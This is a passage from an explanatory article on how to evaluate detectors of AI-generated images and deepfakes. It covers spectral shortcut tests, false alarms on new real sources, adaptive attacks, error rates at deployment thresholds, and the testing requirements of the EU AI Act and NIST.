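At the lowest noise level, generated images changed more than real ones, as the score assumes, though only barely for Stable Diffusion. At the highest level, most generated images changed less than the real ones, so the score ranked them in the wrong order. The noise covered all frequencies, so this test did not produce a frequency map, but a map made at only one strength could mislead in the same way. Strengths close to those found in real and synthetic files are the most informative.

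Even then, a wave that the detector never uses as evidence may easily disturb it, and a map of single waves will miss cues that combine several frequencies.

### Try real material from a new source

The next test uses only real items. The evaluator collects them from cameras, platforms or archives that did not contribute to the training data and counts the false alarms at the original threshold. With this test, Harraq and Aldwairi found that detectors with almost perfect scores flagged over 99 per cent of another collection's real videos.

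They also trained new classifiers to tell one real collection from another. The colour trace separated the real Celeb-DF videos from YouTube videos collected in the same way (AUC 0.727), as did CLIP (AUC 0.968). Such a test shows that the source has left usable cues, but a detector trained on real and fake videos may not have learned them.

False alarms may also rise because the new material shows different people, lighting or subjects. To find out whether frequencies are the cause, the evaluator can adjust the suspect band in the new items to match its level in the old ones, then test the new items again. If the false alarms disappear, the band was probably responsible.

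A test should report results separately for each source. The noise-based score in Zhou and Wang's audit had an overall AUC of 0.692, but its AUC ranged from 0.408 for one generator to 0.931 for another. An average over several sources of real photographs could also hide a failure.

### Attack the whole detector

An evaluator should also run an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the detector and of any filter or check that protects it. The attack has to cover every part of the defence. Zhang and colleagues adapted their attacks to only one of TRIM's two checks, so the other remained largely untested. Testing on a ready-made set of attacked images takes less work and can serve as a first screen, but passing it does not prove that a detector is robust, as Eddoubi and colleagues stress about their RAID dataset.

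If the attack fails, the evaluator has to check that the attack itself works. Its success rate should rise as the permitted change grows, and a large enough change should defeat any detector. If either does not happen, a technical obstacle is probably blocking the attack, such as a filter that hides the gradient.

A successful attack shows that the detector is vulnerable, but not that it relies on a spectral shortcut, because attacks can also exploit weaknesses specific to one set of trained weights. Restricting the attack to one band at a time, as Maiya and colleagues did with object classifiers, gives better evidence. If an attack of the same size succeeds in the suspect band and fails in the control bands, the weakness is at least partly spectral. If it succeeds in every band, removing one band will not protect the detector.

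### Count errors at the threshold people will use

AUC alone can understate how much filtering harms a detector. Removing everything above 4 Hz from the colour traces left the AUC at 0.877, which many readers would take as a moderate decline, but the detectors then missed 85 per cent of the fakes at the original threshold. Most fakes still ranked above most real items, but their scores had fallen below the threshold.

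The consequences depend on how common fakes are. Suppose a platform checks one million images, of which 1 per cent are synthetic. A detector that catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real images produces

- 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500 correct flags
- 0.01 × 990,000 = 9,900 false ones.

If a detector catches 9,500 of 10,000 fakes and wrongly flags about 9,900 genuine items, only 49 per cent of its flags are right, even though both error rates look low. If recompression then cuts detection to 40 per cent and leaves false alarms unchanged, correct flags fall to 4,000 and the share that are right falls to 29 per cent. The number of missed fakes rises from 500 to 6,000.

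The AUC might barely reflect this drop. If the scores of real and synthetic images follow bell curves of equal width, these detection rates correspond to an AUC of 0.998 before recompression and 0.93 after.

The share of flags that are correct can also mislead. Compression often pushes a detector toward calling everything real, which reduces false alarms as well as detections. If the false-alarm rate in the example also fell, to 0.1 per cent, there would be only 990 false flags and 80 per cent of all flags would be correct, but the detector would still miss 6,000 fakes. Evaluators therefore need to report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for every condition. AUC can still show whether a new threshold could restore performance.

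The Brier score can reveal a shift in scores that doesn't affect AUC. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the detector's estimated probability that an item is synthetic and y is 1 for synthetic items and 0 for real ones, so lower is better. In the earlier example, with fakes at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and real images at 0.5 and 0.1, halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged but raises the Brier score from 0.13 to 0.27. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reported both measures in a pilot study of text detectors.

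### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The rule does not apply to companies that only sell detectors.

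The marking and its detection must be robust. The European Commission (2026) defines this in its guidelines on the article as identifying a supplier's content accurately under "both common alterations and adversarial attacks". The requirement applies only as far as is technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art, which need not include experimental research. Many of the frequency-aware methods in recent papers are probably still experimental.

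The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out more detailed measures. Signing it is voluntary and adds no duties beyond the Act, according to the European Commission's web page of the same name. Signatories generally combine an invisible watermark in the content with signed metadata, which is a tamper-evident record attached to the file. They must measure how often detection of these marks fails on varied content, including items from other sources.

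Signatories must then repeat the measurements after ordinary processing, including noise, filtering, compression, cropping, resizing, and printing and scanning a picture. They must also assess attacks that copy, remove or alter the marks. The code sets no maximum error rate. Signatories use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They may choose whether to have independent experts attack the system.

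The filtering test is the code's closest equivalent to a test for spectral shortcuts. It can show that a mark survives a filter, but none of the measures for suppliers involves checking which frequencies detection depends on. Signatories must test against attacks, but they choose the threats they consider plausible, and the code does not specify how much the attacker should know. It therefore does not expressly require testing against an adaptive attack.

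Most detectors that researchers have tested for spectral shortcuts look for traces left by the generator rather than a deliberate mark. Bontcheva and colleagues call this forensic detection and make it optional, because at the time of publication such methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements. A signatory that adds a forensic detector must make its best efforts to keep it in line with the state of the art.

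### What NIST evaluates

NIST's evaluations are voluntary for research teams, so they do not impose requirements on detectors in use. The pilot task for image detectors in *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) covers wholly AI-generated images and excludes pictures that people have only enhanced with AI tools, for example by resizing or sharpening them. These enhanced pictures would be a good test for spectral false alarms, because enhancement changes fine detail without generating a new scene.

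In separate work on deepfakes, NIST does use adversarial attacks, altering selected synthetic images while keeping them realistic to people. It also cites a fall of 45 to 50 per cent in detectors' performance between academic tests and practical use, but this single figure cannot be used to work out how much of the fall comes from frequencies. If NIST prepares the attacked images in advance, without adapting them to each detector, a good result will have the same limit as one on RAID.
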